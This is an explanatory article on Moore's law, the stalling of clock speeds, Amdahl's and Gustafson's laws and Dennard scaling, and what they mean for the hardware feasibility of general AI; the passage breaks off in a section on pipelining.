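# Moore's law, clock speed and parallel computing: what they mean for the feasibility of general AI

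## What are transistor count, clock speed and parallel work?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often mistake it for a law about how fast computers run, which did little harm for decades because processors got faster as their transistor counts grew. Around 2005, clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept growing, and since then most new computing power has come from chips that do more operations at the same time. How much that matters for general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, depends on how much of the work of thinking can be done in parallel.

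### Transistors and clock cycles

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch in which a voltage at one terminal turns the current between two others on or off. A handful of transistors make a logic gate, which does a simple operation such as checking whether both inputs are on, and gates combine into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many such circuits. Its transistor count is the number of transistors on it, or in the whole package if the manufacturer joins several pieces of silicon into one unit. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2012), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer design, lists 134,000 transistors for the Intel 80286, a processor from 1982. The chip designer NVIDIA gives 336 billion for Rubin, its 2026 AI processor, which has two large pieces of silicon in one package.

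Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of area. It is a better measure of miniaturisation than transistor count, because a company can raise the count by making a bigger chip. Halving a transistor's length and width quadruples the density. Around 2011, Hennessy and Patterson put annual growth at about 35% for density and 10% to 20% for chip area. Together these doubled the transistor count every 18 to 24 months.

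Clock speed, which is separate from transistor count, is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. In each cycle, or tick of a steady timing signal, the processor's circuits complete one small step. At one gigahertz (GHz), a processor runs a billion cycles a second, each lasting a nanosecond. The 80286 ran at 12.5 million cycles a second, and an Intel Core i7 from 2010 ran at 3.3 billion.

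How long a program takes depends on the clock and on two other things. A program is a long list of instructions, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory", and an instruction may need several cycles. The runtime equation multiplies the three quantities:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

Seconds per cycle is one divided by the clock speed. A program of 12 billion instructions, at one cycle each on a 4 GHz processor, takes 12 billion × 1 × 0.25 nanoseconds, or 3 seconds. Doubling the clock speed would halve that time if the number of instructions and the cycles per instruction stayed the same. Often they do not, so clock speed is an imperfect measure of even a single processor's speed. Intel's Pentium Pro of 1997 ran at 200 megahertz and took 10 cycles to complete a simple operation. The Pentium 4 of 2001 ran at 1,500 megahertz and took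 22. The clock was 7.5 times as fast, but the delay fell only from 50 nanoseconds to about 15.

### One fast core or four slow ones

A core is a part of a chip that can run a program's instructions by itself. Until the early 2000s, an ordinary processor had one core. The Core i7 of 2010 had four, and graphics processing units (GPUs), now the main hardware for AI, have thousands of simple arithmetic units working at once. Engineers usually measure the work such chips do in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part, and their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA rates its Rubin GPU at up to 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations a second, when it works with very coarse four-bit numbers.

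A figure like that measures throughput, the amount of work finished per second, whereas latency is the time one operation or task takes from start to finish. A bakery that adds a second oven can bake twice as many loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes forty minutes. Throughput was improving faster than latency long before clock speeds stalled, and continued to afterward. In Hennessy and Patterson's table, the latency of a simple operation fell 80-fold between the 80286 and the Core i7, from 320 nanoseconds to 4, while throughput rose 25,000-fold, from 2 million instructions a second to 50 billion.

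Two imaginary chips, one with a single 4 GHz core and the other with four 1 GHz cores, have the same peak throughput because each can execute 4 billion one-cycle instructions a second. Suppose each chip runs the 12-billion-instruction program.

| The program | One core at 4 GHz | Four cores at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Splits into four equal, independent parts | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Half of it splits; the other half has to run in order | 3 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
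| Every step needs the result of the step before | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

Work like that in the top row is parallelisable. A typical example is a simulation that repeats the same random trial a million times and averages the results, because no trial depends on the result of another. Engineers call such jobs "embarrassingly parallel", and according to lecture slides from TU Delft, the Dutch technical university, these are the only jobs that anyone should expect to finish ten times sooner on ten processors. Work like that in the bottom row is serial. An example is squaring a number, keeping the last hundred digits, squaring those, and repeating this a million times. With this method, each squaring needs the result of the one before it, so three of the four cores sit idle.

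The slow cores are never faster in this comparison, and they can be slower even on work that splits perfectly. Suppose four people each bring a job of 3 billion instructions. The fast core finishes one job every 0.75 seconds and the last at 3 seconds, while the four slow cores all finish at 3 seconds. Designers switched to many cores because of power and heat. GPUs take the same tradeoff much further. NVIDIA's programming guide describes them as giving up single-thread performance (the speed of one sequence of instructions) for much greater total throughput.

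### Amdahl's law

Most real programs resemble the middle row of the table. Amdahl's law gives the maximum speed-up such a program can get from extra processors, and takes only a few lines to derive.

Say that the job takes one unit of time on one processor. Let p be the share of that time that goes on parallelisable work, so that 1 − p is the serial share. With N processors the parallelisable part takes p/N. The serial part takes as long as before. The new running time is therefore (1 − p) + p/N, and the speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

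S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.95 and N = 1,000, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.00095 and S is 19.6, so a thousand processors make the job about 20 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed 20 with this p, because as N grows, p/N approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Most of the money spent on that machine is wasted, because the first hundred processors already give a speed-up of 16.8. With p = 0.999, the same thousand processors give a speed-up of about 500, roughly 25 times as much.

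The law is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, though the paper it comes from contains no equations. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was defending the single fast processor against people who expected future computers to connect many. He estimated that about 40% of the instructions in the programs of the day were "housekeeping", the moving and arranging of data, which looked sequential. He thought programmers might halve the housekeeping but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit throughput to five to seven times the sequential rate, which is what the formula gives for a serial share between a fifth and a seventh. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

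Amdahl also estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other. Processors also take time to exchange intermediate results, and beyond some point adding another processor increases communication time by more than it reduces computing time, so the job slows down. Amdahl's formula leaves out these losses, so for a fixed job it gives an upper limit on speedup that real machines fall short of.

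The share p in Amdahl's law has to come from timing the job before adding processors. Hennessy and Patterson list measuring it afterwards as a common mistake, and the error can be large. In the example with p = 0.95, serial work takes 5% of the run on one processor. On a thousand processors, the whole run takes 0.05095 of the original time and the serial part still takes 0.05, so the same program now appears to be 98% serial.

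### Gustafson's reply

Twenty-one years later, results from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States seemed to contradict the law. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported on three programs that Sandia had run on a machine with 1,024 processors. They simulated stress in a beam, waves on a surface and the unstable flow of a fluid. Serial work made up 0.4% to 0.8% of them. For shares like these, Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 times, but the programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as on one processor.

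The explanation is that Amdahl's formula keeps the job the same size as the machine grows, but scientists with a thousand processors usually run a bigger job. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallelisable part grows with the machine, while serial work such as start-up and program loading stays about the same. Gustafson argued that it is more realistic to hold the running time constant and let the problem grow.

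His formula, which he credits to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, starts from the parallel machine. Let the run there take one unit of time, with a share p of it on parallel work. A single processor would need (1 − p) for the serial part and N times p for the rest, so the scaled speed-up is

S = (1 − p) + pN

For p = 0.95 and N = 1,000, the speedup is 0.05 + 950, or about 950. Amdahl's formula gives about 20 for the same values.

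| Processors | Amdahl, p = 0.95 | Gustafson, p = 0.95 | Amdahl, p = 0.999 | Gustafson, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 | 91 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 | 500 | 999 |
| Without limit | 20 | no ceiling | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Both formulas are correct. They are also consistent, because p means something different in each. Gustafson measures p on the parallel machine, which the textbook warns users of Amdahl's formula not to do. If a run takes one unit of time on a thousand processors and 5% of that time is serial, one processor would need about 950 units, of which the serial part would take 0.05. Measured on one processor, as Amdahl's formula requires, the job is 99.995% parallelisable, and the formula also gives a speedup of about 950. The dispute is about whether the serial part of a job grows with the job, and in Sandia's simulations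 it hardly grew.

Gustafson's speed-up, however, comes from doing more work in the same time, not from finishing the same work sooner. A machine with a thousand processors does 950 times as much work in an hour as a single processor, but it does not finish the single processor's hour of work in four seconds. This suits anyone who wants a more detailed simulation or a larger neural network, but Amdahl's law still limits the speed-up on a fixed problem.

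### General AI and feasibility

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed definition. "Most of the intellectual tasks that people can do" is close to the wording used by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition and objects that it is not really general, because it covers only what humans do and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters less for a question about computing power, where human thought is the natural yardstick.

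*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI uses an economic definition of AGI, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*).

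Whether general AI already exists depends on how it is defined. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Also that September, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines met some older definitions several years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions require. Existing hardware has therefore proved sufficient under the looser definitions, but whether it is sufficient under the stricter ones remains an open question.

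In hardware terms, general AI is feasible if there is enough computing power to run it, at a cost someone can afford, and if it produces results in a usable time. Adding chips increases computing power but may do little to shorten the wait, because a system with enormous throughput could still take a year on a problem whose steps must be done in sequence. This definition leaves out whether anyone knows how to write the software.

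### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that stalled clocks are no great obstacle to general AI runs as follows.

1. Moore's law concerns transistor count, not clock speed.
2. A stalled clock therefore does not end Moore's law.
3. Chip designers can turn extra transistors into more parallel computing.
4. Intelligence is largely parallelisable.
5. So general AI is more feasible than clock speeds suggest.

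The second step follows from the first, although Moore's law might still end for other reasons. The argument depends much more on the fourth step, and on what "largely" means there. Intelligence could be called largely parallelisable at either 95% or 99.9%, but these figures lead to very different machines for a task of fixed size. The conclusion is also only a comparison, so general AI could be more feasible than clock speeds suggest and still cost more than anyone would pay.

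## What did Moore's law originally say?

Moore's law began as a forecast about the cost of making electronics. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a short article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Gordon Moore argued that within ten years the cheapest way to build a circuit might be to put 65,000 components on one chip. Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and co-founded Intel three years later. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that chips at the time cost much more than the same circuits assembled from separate parts, and that the main buyer was the military. He wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the way to make electronics cheaply.

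### The cheapest number of components

The argument rests on two effects that pull in opposite directions. A manufacturer prints all of a chip's components onto the silicon in the same series of steps, so a simple chip with 20 components costs about as much to make as one with 10, and each component costs half as much. But every added component is another place for a defect, and a single defect can ruin the whole chip. The yield, meaning the share of chips that work, therefore falls as the chip gets more complex, and the good chips have to pay for the bad ones:

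cost per component = cost of making one chip / (number of components × yield)

Moore gave no formula for the yield, but a simple assumption produces a cost curve of the right shape. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and each extra component cuts the yield by 2%. With 10 components, 82% of the chips work and each usable component costs $1.22. With 50, only 36% work, but the cost per component falls to 55 cents. With 200, fewer than 2% work and the cost climbs to $2.84. The cost is lowest at about 50 components. Better manufacturing reduces that minimum cost and moves it to a more complex chip. If the loss halves to 1% per component, the lowest cost is 27 cents, at about 100 components.

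In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level, and to 65,000 by 1975.

Sceptics thought low yields would make this impossible. As Moore later described their reasoning, only 10% to 20% of individual transistors were usable, so a circuit of eight would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about once in 390,000 attempts. Moore replied in his article that manufacturers already made ordinary integrated circuits with yields close to those of single devices. He saw no physical barrier to improving yields further and thought it needed only engineering effort.

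### Ten doublings

Moore wrote that the best number of components had grown "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year". He had very little data: in *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Brooks reads five points off the original graph, with 1 component in 1959, then 8, 16, 32 and 64 in the years 1962 to 1965. The last point was for a device with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale. Moore drew a line through the points and extended it by ten years.

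| Year | Doubling from 64 | Doubling from 50 | Figures in Moore's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 64 | 50 | 50 |
| 1966 | 128 | 100 | |
| 1967 | 256 | 200 | |
| 1968 | 512 | 400 | |
| 1969 | 1,024 | 800 | |
| 1970 | 2,048 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 4,096 | 3,200 | |
| 1972 | 8,192 | 6,400 | |
| 1973 | 16,384 | 12,800 | |
| 1974 | 32,768 | 25,600 | |
| 1975 | 65,536 | 51,200 | 65,000 |

Tom Halfhill, writing in the trade journal Microprocessor Report (2004), complained that Moore's numbers are inconsistent, since doubling 50 every year gives neither 1,000 nor 65,000. The 65,000 fits the graph, which starts from 64. The 1,000 seems to come from a separate projection. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore merged two arguments. One used cost curves, which put the cheapest number of components per chip at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. That is a fivefold rise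 in three years, while yearly doubling would give an eightfold rise. The other used actual chips and assumed that each had the cheapest number of components for its year. Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997) that precision was not important for his argument.

Moore checked that 65,000 components would fit. Fairchild could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Existing optical methods of printing circuits were good enough for that. The original forecast therefore did not depend on making transistors smaller, although people now often describe Moore's law as a law of miniaturisation.

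"Components" is also a wider term than "transistors". Moore also counted resistors, which limit current, and diodes, which let current through in only one direction. According to Brooks, a chip generally had many more components than transistors, though the ratio fell over time. Tuomi dates the habit of counting only transistors to the mid-1970s.

### The passage on speed

Moore's forecast did not cover clock speed. He discussed how fast circuits run only in a short section on heat, where he asked whether tens of thousands of components on a single chip would overheat. He gave two reasons why they would not. A chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. Most of the power goes into charging and discharging the wires and other parts of the circuit, which need less charge when the circuit is smaller. He concluded that a smaller structure could run "at higher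 speed for the same power per unit area".

This is an early, informal version of Dennard scaling, a rule from 1974, so the later association of Moore's law with speed has some basis in the original article. But Moore used it to explain why dense chips would not melt, and he attached no rate, date or number to it, so nobody could derive a yearly rise in clock speed from it.

### The 1975 revision

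Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, revisited his forecast at an engineering conference. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he examined the sources of the growth in components since 1959, which was about 65,000-fold according to the yearly doubling rule.

Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines for about 32. Lines were about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide on the first integrated circuits of 1961 and 5 micrometres wide on those of 1975. A fivefold reduction in both length and width fits 25 times as many components into the same area, but Moore's figure is 32 because it comes from a trend line fitted to the whole period. Multiplying the two factors gives 640, which left a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore credited this to "circuit and device" advances, which he also called cleverness. Engineers had reduced the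 space wasted on wiring and on insulation between components, and had made the components themselves as small as the line width allowed.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Equivalent number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All together | about 65,000 | 16 |

Moore expected the first two trends to continue, but the gains from cleverness were running out. The densest chip on his graph was a charge-coupled device, a type of memory that passes packets of charge from one cell to the next and needs no electrical contacts inside the array. Its cells were already almost as close together as they could be. Moore thought better packing might yield another factor of four at most.

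Without cleverness, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines, which had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore later said he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half of the total "for simplicity's sake". That left eight of the 16 doublings for the other two factors, or one every two years. At a public event in 2005, transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), he said the pace since 1975 had been closer to 21 months. His factors give the same figure before rounding, although the match may be partly luck.

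Moore was wrong about when the slowdown would come. He knew that Intel had denser charge-coupled memories on the way, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for about five more years and to slow by the end of the decade. The new memories failed as products because stray radiation from the packaging material wiped out stored bits, and the rate of doubling dropped immediately.

Tuomi raises a more serious objection. The memory chip at the 1975 end of Moore's graph held 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components, then calculated as if it had 64,000. If Tuomi is right, the 1965 forecast was wrong, because no chip in 1975 had 65,000 components. Moore nearly conceded this in 2005, when he said that he had predicted ten doublings and "only got nine". The two-year figure still holds, because a smaller total would reduce the contribution of cleverness, which Moore expected to lose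 anyway, and leave the other two factors unchanged.

The revision also changed which chips the law described. In 1965 Moore had projected the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips available. Most products were far simpler; Intel's 8080 processor of the mid-1970s, for example, had 4,500 transistors. *Moore on Moore*, from the newsletter The Chip Letter, calls it a myth that the law describes the largest possible chip. The article is right about the 1965 version, but its claim is hard to reconcile with the 1975 one.

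### How it became a law about speed

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a friend of Moore's, named the law in the 1970s, though accounts differ on the year. Mollick (2006), who traced the history of the idea, thinks that two 1977 articles by Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, made it famous. Noyce reprinted Moore's graph but dropped the word "complex" from its label. An uneven history then looked like a steady natural trend, because readers could no longer tell that Moore had picked only chips near the technical limit and had left out 1966 and 1967, when no product came close to it.

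The microprocessor brought speed into Moore's law. Memory chips pack transistors more densely than processors do, so processors compared poorly on a graph of component counts. Processors also improved in ways that transistor counts don't measure. Mollick cites Intel's 486, which ran 20 million instructions a second in 1989, 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, all with the same number of transistors. People began to chart processors by instructions per second and to call that curve Moore's law as well.

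The familiar figure of 18 months comes from David House, who spent 22 years at Intel and hosted the event in 2005. He told the audience that a doubling of transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors". Because transistors were also getting faster, he estimated that performance doubled about every 18 months, and Intel promoted that number. House said he had always presented it as a corollary to Moore's law, but people confused the two and began to say that transistor counts doubled every 18 months. Moore, sitting beside him, agreed. House linked the campaign to the rivalry between two styles of processor design, which suggests the late 1980s or early 1990s, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* dates his change to around 1975.

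Before this, Halfhill had supposed in Microprocessor Report that people had taken the midpoint of 12 and 24 months, and none of the authors Mollick asked could trace the 18-month figure. House's account is first-hand and Moore confirmed it, so it deserves more weight.

Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 over ten years, while doubling every 18 months gives about 100. House's figure therefore depends on faster transistors adding another factor of about three each decade, and on performance rising in proportion to both speed and transistor count.

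Moore repeatedly denied having given the 18-month figure. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American in 1997. The journalist had opened that interview by describing Moore's law as a doubling of computer power each year. According to Tuomi, Intel, Moore's own company, still stated on its website in April 2002 that he had predicted a doubling of transistors every 18 months in his original paper. Tuomi also found that Bill Gates had applied the law to the processing power of a chip, and Al Gore to computing power in general.

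Meanwhile the industry had turned the forecast into a target. Moore recalled that chip makers at first followed the trend without analysing it, then noticed that a new generation of manufacturing technology arrived every three years and set out to keep that pace. Later they moved to a two-year cycle, each hoping to get ahead of the others. They wrote the goals into a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

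*Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (ITRS, 2003), written by industry experts, includes clock speed in its glossary definition of Moore's law. The definition credits Moore with observing that both the number of functions on a chip and processor performance double every 1.5 to 2 years, where performance is clock frequency multiplied by instructions per clock cycle. Elsewhere, the the document gives an expected doubling time of three years for processor transistor counts. Clock speeds then levelled off, and by the 2009 edition, which Allan (2010) reproduces, the formula had been removed, leaving only the words "and also performance".

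Other writers extended Moore's law to any exponential gain in computing. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, treats it as one part of a much longer rise in computing power per dollar. The companion website to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart that runs from 1976 to 2016. Its values from 2001 onward are industry projections from 2002, and clock speeds stopped following such projections around the time the book came out.

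### The strict and the loose meaning

In the strict sense, Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip and, in most versions, what they cost. Standards bodies use it this way. *Moore's law*, an entry in the official dictionary of the chemistry body IUPAC, defines it as a doubling of transistors about every two years and notes that it applies more fundamentally to advances in lithography, the optical printing of circuits. *Moore's Law*, from IEEE, the main professional association of electrical engineers, adds a matching fall in the cost per transistor. Intel's *Press Kit* says the count doubles "with minimal rise in cost". People also use the term loosely for growth in processor speed, computing power or computing power per dollar, usually with a doubling time of 18 months.

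The loose reading of Moore's law, as a claim about performance, is more defensible than purists allow, because words take their meaning from use and people have used the term this way for decades. Chemeketa Community College's *Moore's Law*, a page of a computer science textbook, tells students that Moore was writing about transistors but then adopts the performance version. Even Mollick opens his history by calling it a law about "the speed of computers". Moore did not insist on a strict definition. Asked in 2005 about the term's spread to genetics and robotics, he said he was "happy to take credit for all of them", and a year later he wrote that he hesitated to dwell on the history of his predictions in case he restricted the definition. House's point that customers pay for what a computer can do, and have no use for transistors as such, also supports the loose reading.

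But the loose version is very hard to test. Halfhill calculated in Microprocessor Report what each doubling time implies for 2004, starting from 50 components in 1965. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion components, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. The Intel processors he compared them with had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. Someone who can choose the doubling time, and whether to measure transistors, speed or price, can find support for the law in almost any chip. Moore's own forecasts are easier to check. His revised forecast, doubling every year until about 1980 and every two years after that, gives about 6.7 billion components if extended to 2004, about 11 times the count of the largest of those processors.

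The two readings can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. In late 2004, when Intel was retreating from higher clock speeds, some commentators announced the end of Moore's law. Halfhill correctly replied that the law concerned the number of components, and that chips with several cores would keep adding transistors even if their clocks did not get much faster. By contrast, Fortune (2024) concluded that the law was "strictly speaking" no longer valid because transistor counts had stopped doubling every two years, but that this hardly mattered while computing kept advancing.

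The strict reading of Moore's law is better for judging what hardware can do because it separates quantities that no longer move together, whereas "performance" can mean either latency or throughput. The law concerns transistor count, not clock speed, in both of Moore's papers (if "transistor" stands in for "component") and in the formal definitions used today, but not in the definition the chip industry published in a 2003 glossary. An engineer who had learned the law from that glossary had good reason to think in 2005 that it was failing.

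## Why did clock speeds rise with transistor counts, and why did they stop?

For about thirty years, smaller transistors switched faster and could run at lower voltages, which limited the heat they produced. Clock speeds therefore rose along with transistor counts. They levelled off around 2004, mainly because voltages could not fall much further, and without lower voltages, faster clocks made chips too hot to cool cheaply.

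Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and used half a watt, according to *CPU DB*, a 2012 Stanford study of 790 processors. Intel's 8088 ran at 5 megahertz in 1979, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* puts the increase since the 8088 at more than 750 times in 25 years, so clock speed doubled about every 2.6 years.

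### Dennard scaling

Nine years after Moore's remark about smaller circuits running faster, IBM engineers turned the idea into an exact rule. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed dividing a transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by the same factor. The concentration of impurities in the silicon, which controls how it conducts, rises by that factor. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, so electrons move as fast as before but travel a shorter distance.

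A typical factor for one generation of manufacturing technology is 1.4, roughly the square root of two. The effects follow in order:

1. Length and width each fall by 1.4. A transistor takes up half the area, so density doubles.
2. Voltage falls by 1.4, and so does the current through the transistor.
3. Capacitance, the charge that a part of the circuit stores per volt, also falls by 1.4. Halving the area would halve it, but a thinner insulator raises it by 1.4.
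4. The delay of a circuit is the charge it has to move divided by the current, or C × V / I. The charge halves and the current falls by 1.4, so the delay falls by 1.4 and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.

Heat depends on power. Each time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges its capacitance, which takes energy proportional to C × V². Multiplying by the number of cycles per second gives the power:

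P = C × V² × f

The full formula also includes the share of circuits that switch in a given cycle, which shrinking does not change. After one generation, C is 1/1.4 of its old value, V² is about half and f is 1.4 times as high. The changes in capacitance and frequency cancel, so each transistor uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in each square millimetre, so power per area stays about the same. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives the same calculation for any shrink factor.

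Dennard and his colleagues tested the rule with a factor of five, comparing transistors that had an insulator 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick with transistors that had one 20 nanometres thick. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets behaved almost identically. Dennard's team concluded that a chip could hold many more circuits and its cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged".

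### The same calculation with the voltage fixed

Voltage matters most in the power equation because it is squared. The table shows how an imaginary chip changes over one generation, first under Dennard's rule and then with the voltage held constant.

| | Old chip | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square centimetre | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million | 200 million |
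| Capacitance of each (old chip = 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1.4 V | 1.0 V | 1.4 V | 1.4 V |
| Clock speed | 2 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2 GHz |
| Power per square centimetre | 50 W | 50 W | 100 W | 70 W |

If voltage stays fixed and clock speed rises in step with transistor switching speed, power per area doubles each generation. After five generations it would be 32 times as high. Keeping the clock speed fixed too would slow the growth in heat, but power per area would still rise 1.4-fold each generation, because transistor density doubles while the capacitance of each transistor falls by a factor of only 1.4.

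Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, also find that power density rises fourfold over two generations when the clock speed rises. In principle, keeping the voltage fixed should speed transistors up by more than a factor of 1.4, because the electric field gets stronger. They assume that other effects cancel the extra gain, such as electrons moving less easily through a strong field.

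Chip makers had kept the voltage fixed once before. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, processors stayed at 5 volts so that they would work with other parts, while the smallest features on a chip shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. This was possible because of a one-time gain from switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power except when it changes state. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that a CMOS processor needed about a tenth of the power of a similar chip of the older type.

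Voltages then began to fall, though sources disagree about how closely they followed Dennard's rule. Horowitz and colleagues find that voltage fell roughly in proportion to feature size until the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. *CPU DB* and Dennard's 2006 paper find that it fell only with the square root of feature size or of transistor length. On the second account, power density would have risen about 1.4-fold in each generation even if clock speeds had risen no faster than the transistors improved.

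### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a level called the threshold voltage. Below this level, an energy barrier holds back most electrons. Heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get across, so a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off.

The size of this leak depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature it is about 26 millivolts. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that each extra 26 millivolts of barrier cuts the leakage by a little less than a factor of three. The gate controls the barrier imperfectly, so in practice the leakage of a transistor that is off follows

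leakage ∝ e^(−threshold voltage / (1.3 × kT/q))

Shrinking a transistor doesn't change kT/q, but Dennard's rule lowers the threshold voltage with each shrink, so leakage grows exponentially. In a chip at 100 °C, kT/q is about 32 millivolts, and lowering the threshold by 96 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten. The council's rule of thumb is a tenfold increase for every 100 millivolts.

Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was so small that designers could tolerate a tenfold increase, and then another. By the time the threshold had fallen to 300 millivolts, each transistor leaked 100,000 times as much, and chips had far more transistors.

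Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage avoids the extra leakage but makes the transistor slower. When a transistor is on, its current depends roughly on the difference between the two voltages. Two generations of Dennard scaling would reduce a 1.2-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold to about 0.61 and 0.15 volts, a difference of 0.46 volts. If the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, the difference is only 0.31 volts, so the transistor carries about a third less current than Dennard's rule requires and takes correspondingly longer to switch.

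Designers therefore have to balance leakage against switching power. A higher threshold voltage reduces leakage, but the chip then needs a higher supply voltage to keep its speed, which increases switching power. Total power is lowest when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the heavy leakage of fast chips was thus intentional. According to Dennard's 2006 paper, fast processors reached this balance at the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. A lower supply voltage would have increased the total power needed for the same performance.

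The 1974 paper had already identified behaviour below the threshold as one area where transistors "fail to scale", and raised concerns about the effect on memory chips. Because the thermal voltage is proportional to temperature, the paper considered lowering the temperature by the same factor as everything else. For its factor of five, that would have meant going from room temperature to about −213 °C. It rejected the idea partly because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the other scaling relations.

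The National Research Council also judged that for most computers the cost of refrigeration would far exceed the gains, though it might be worthwhile in large computing centres. Changing the material does not help much either, because graphene and nanotube transistors also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier. Devices in which electrons tunnel through a barrier could avoid the limit but tend to carry too little current to be fast. The council notes that nerve cells run reliably on about 100 millivolts, because the proteins that open and close their channels each carry several units of charge.

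Voltages have still fallen a little. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019) describes how the finFET, a transistor with an upright, fin-shaped channel that leaks less when off, allowed another small reduction after 2012. By 2019 the supply voltage was just under 1 volt. Lowering the voltage from 5 volts to 1 cuts the energy of each switching event 25-fold, but most of that drop in voltage happened before clock speeds stalled.

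### Shorter steps and faster clocks

Dennard scaling alone would have raised clock speeds 1.4-fold in each generation. Horowitz and colleagues found that clock speeds had instead roughly doubled, because designers were also reducing the amount of work done in each cycle.

The main technique is pipelining, which works like an assembly line. A processor splits the handling of an instruction into stages, such as fetching it, decoding it and carrying it out, and works on a different instruction in each stage. Each clock cycle only has to be long enough for the slowest stage. More, shorter stages therefore let the clock run faster, even if the transistors are no better.

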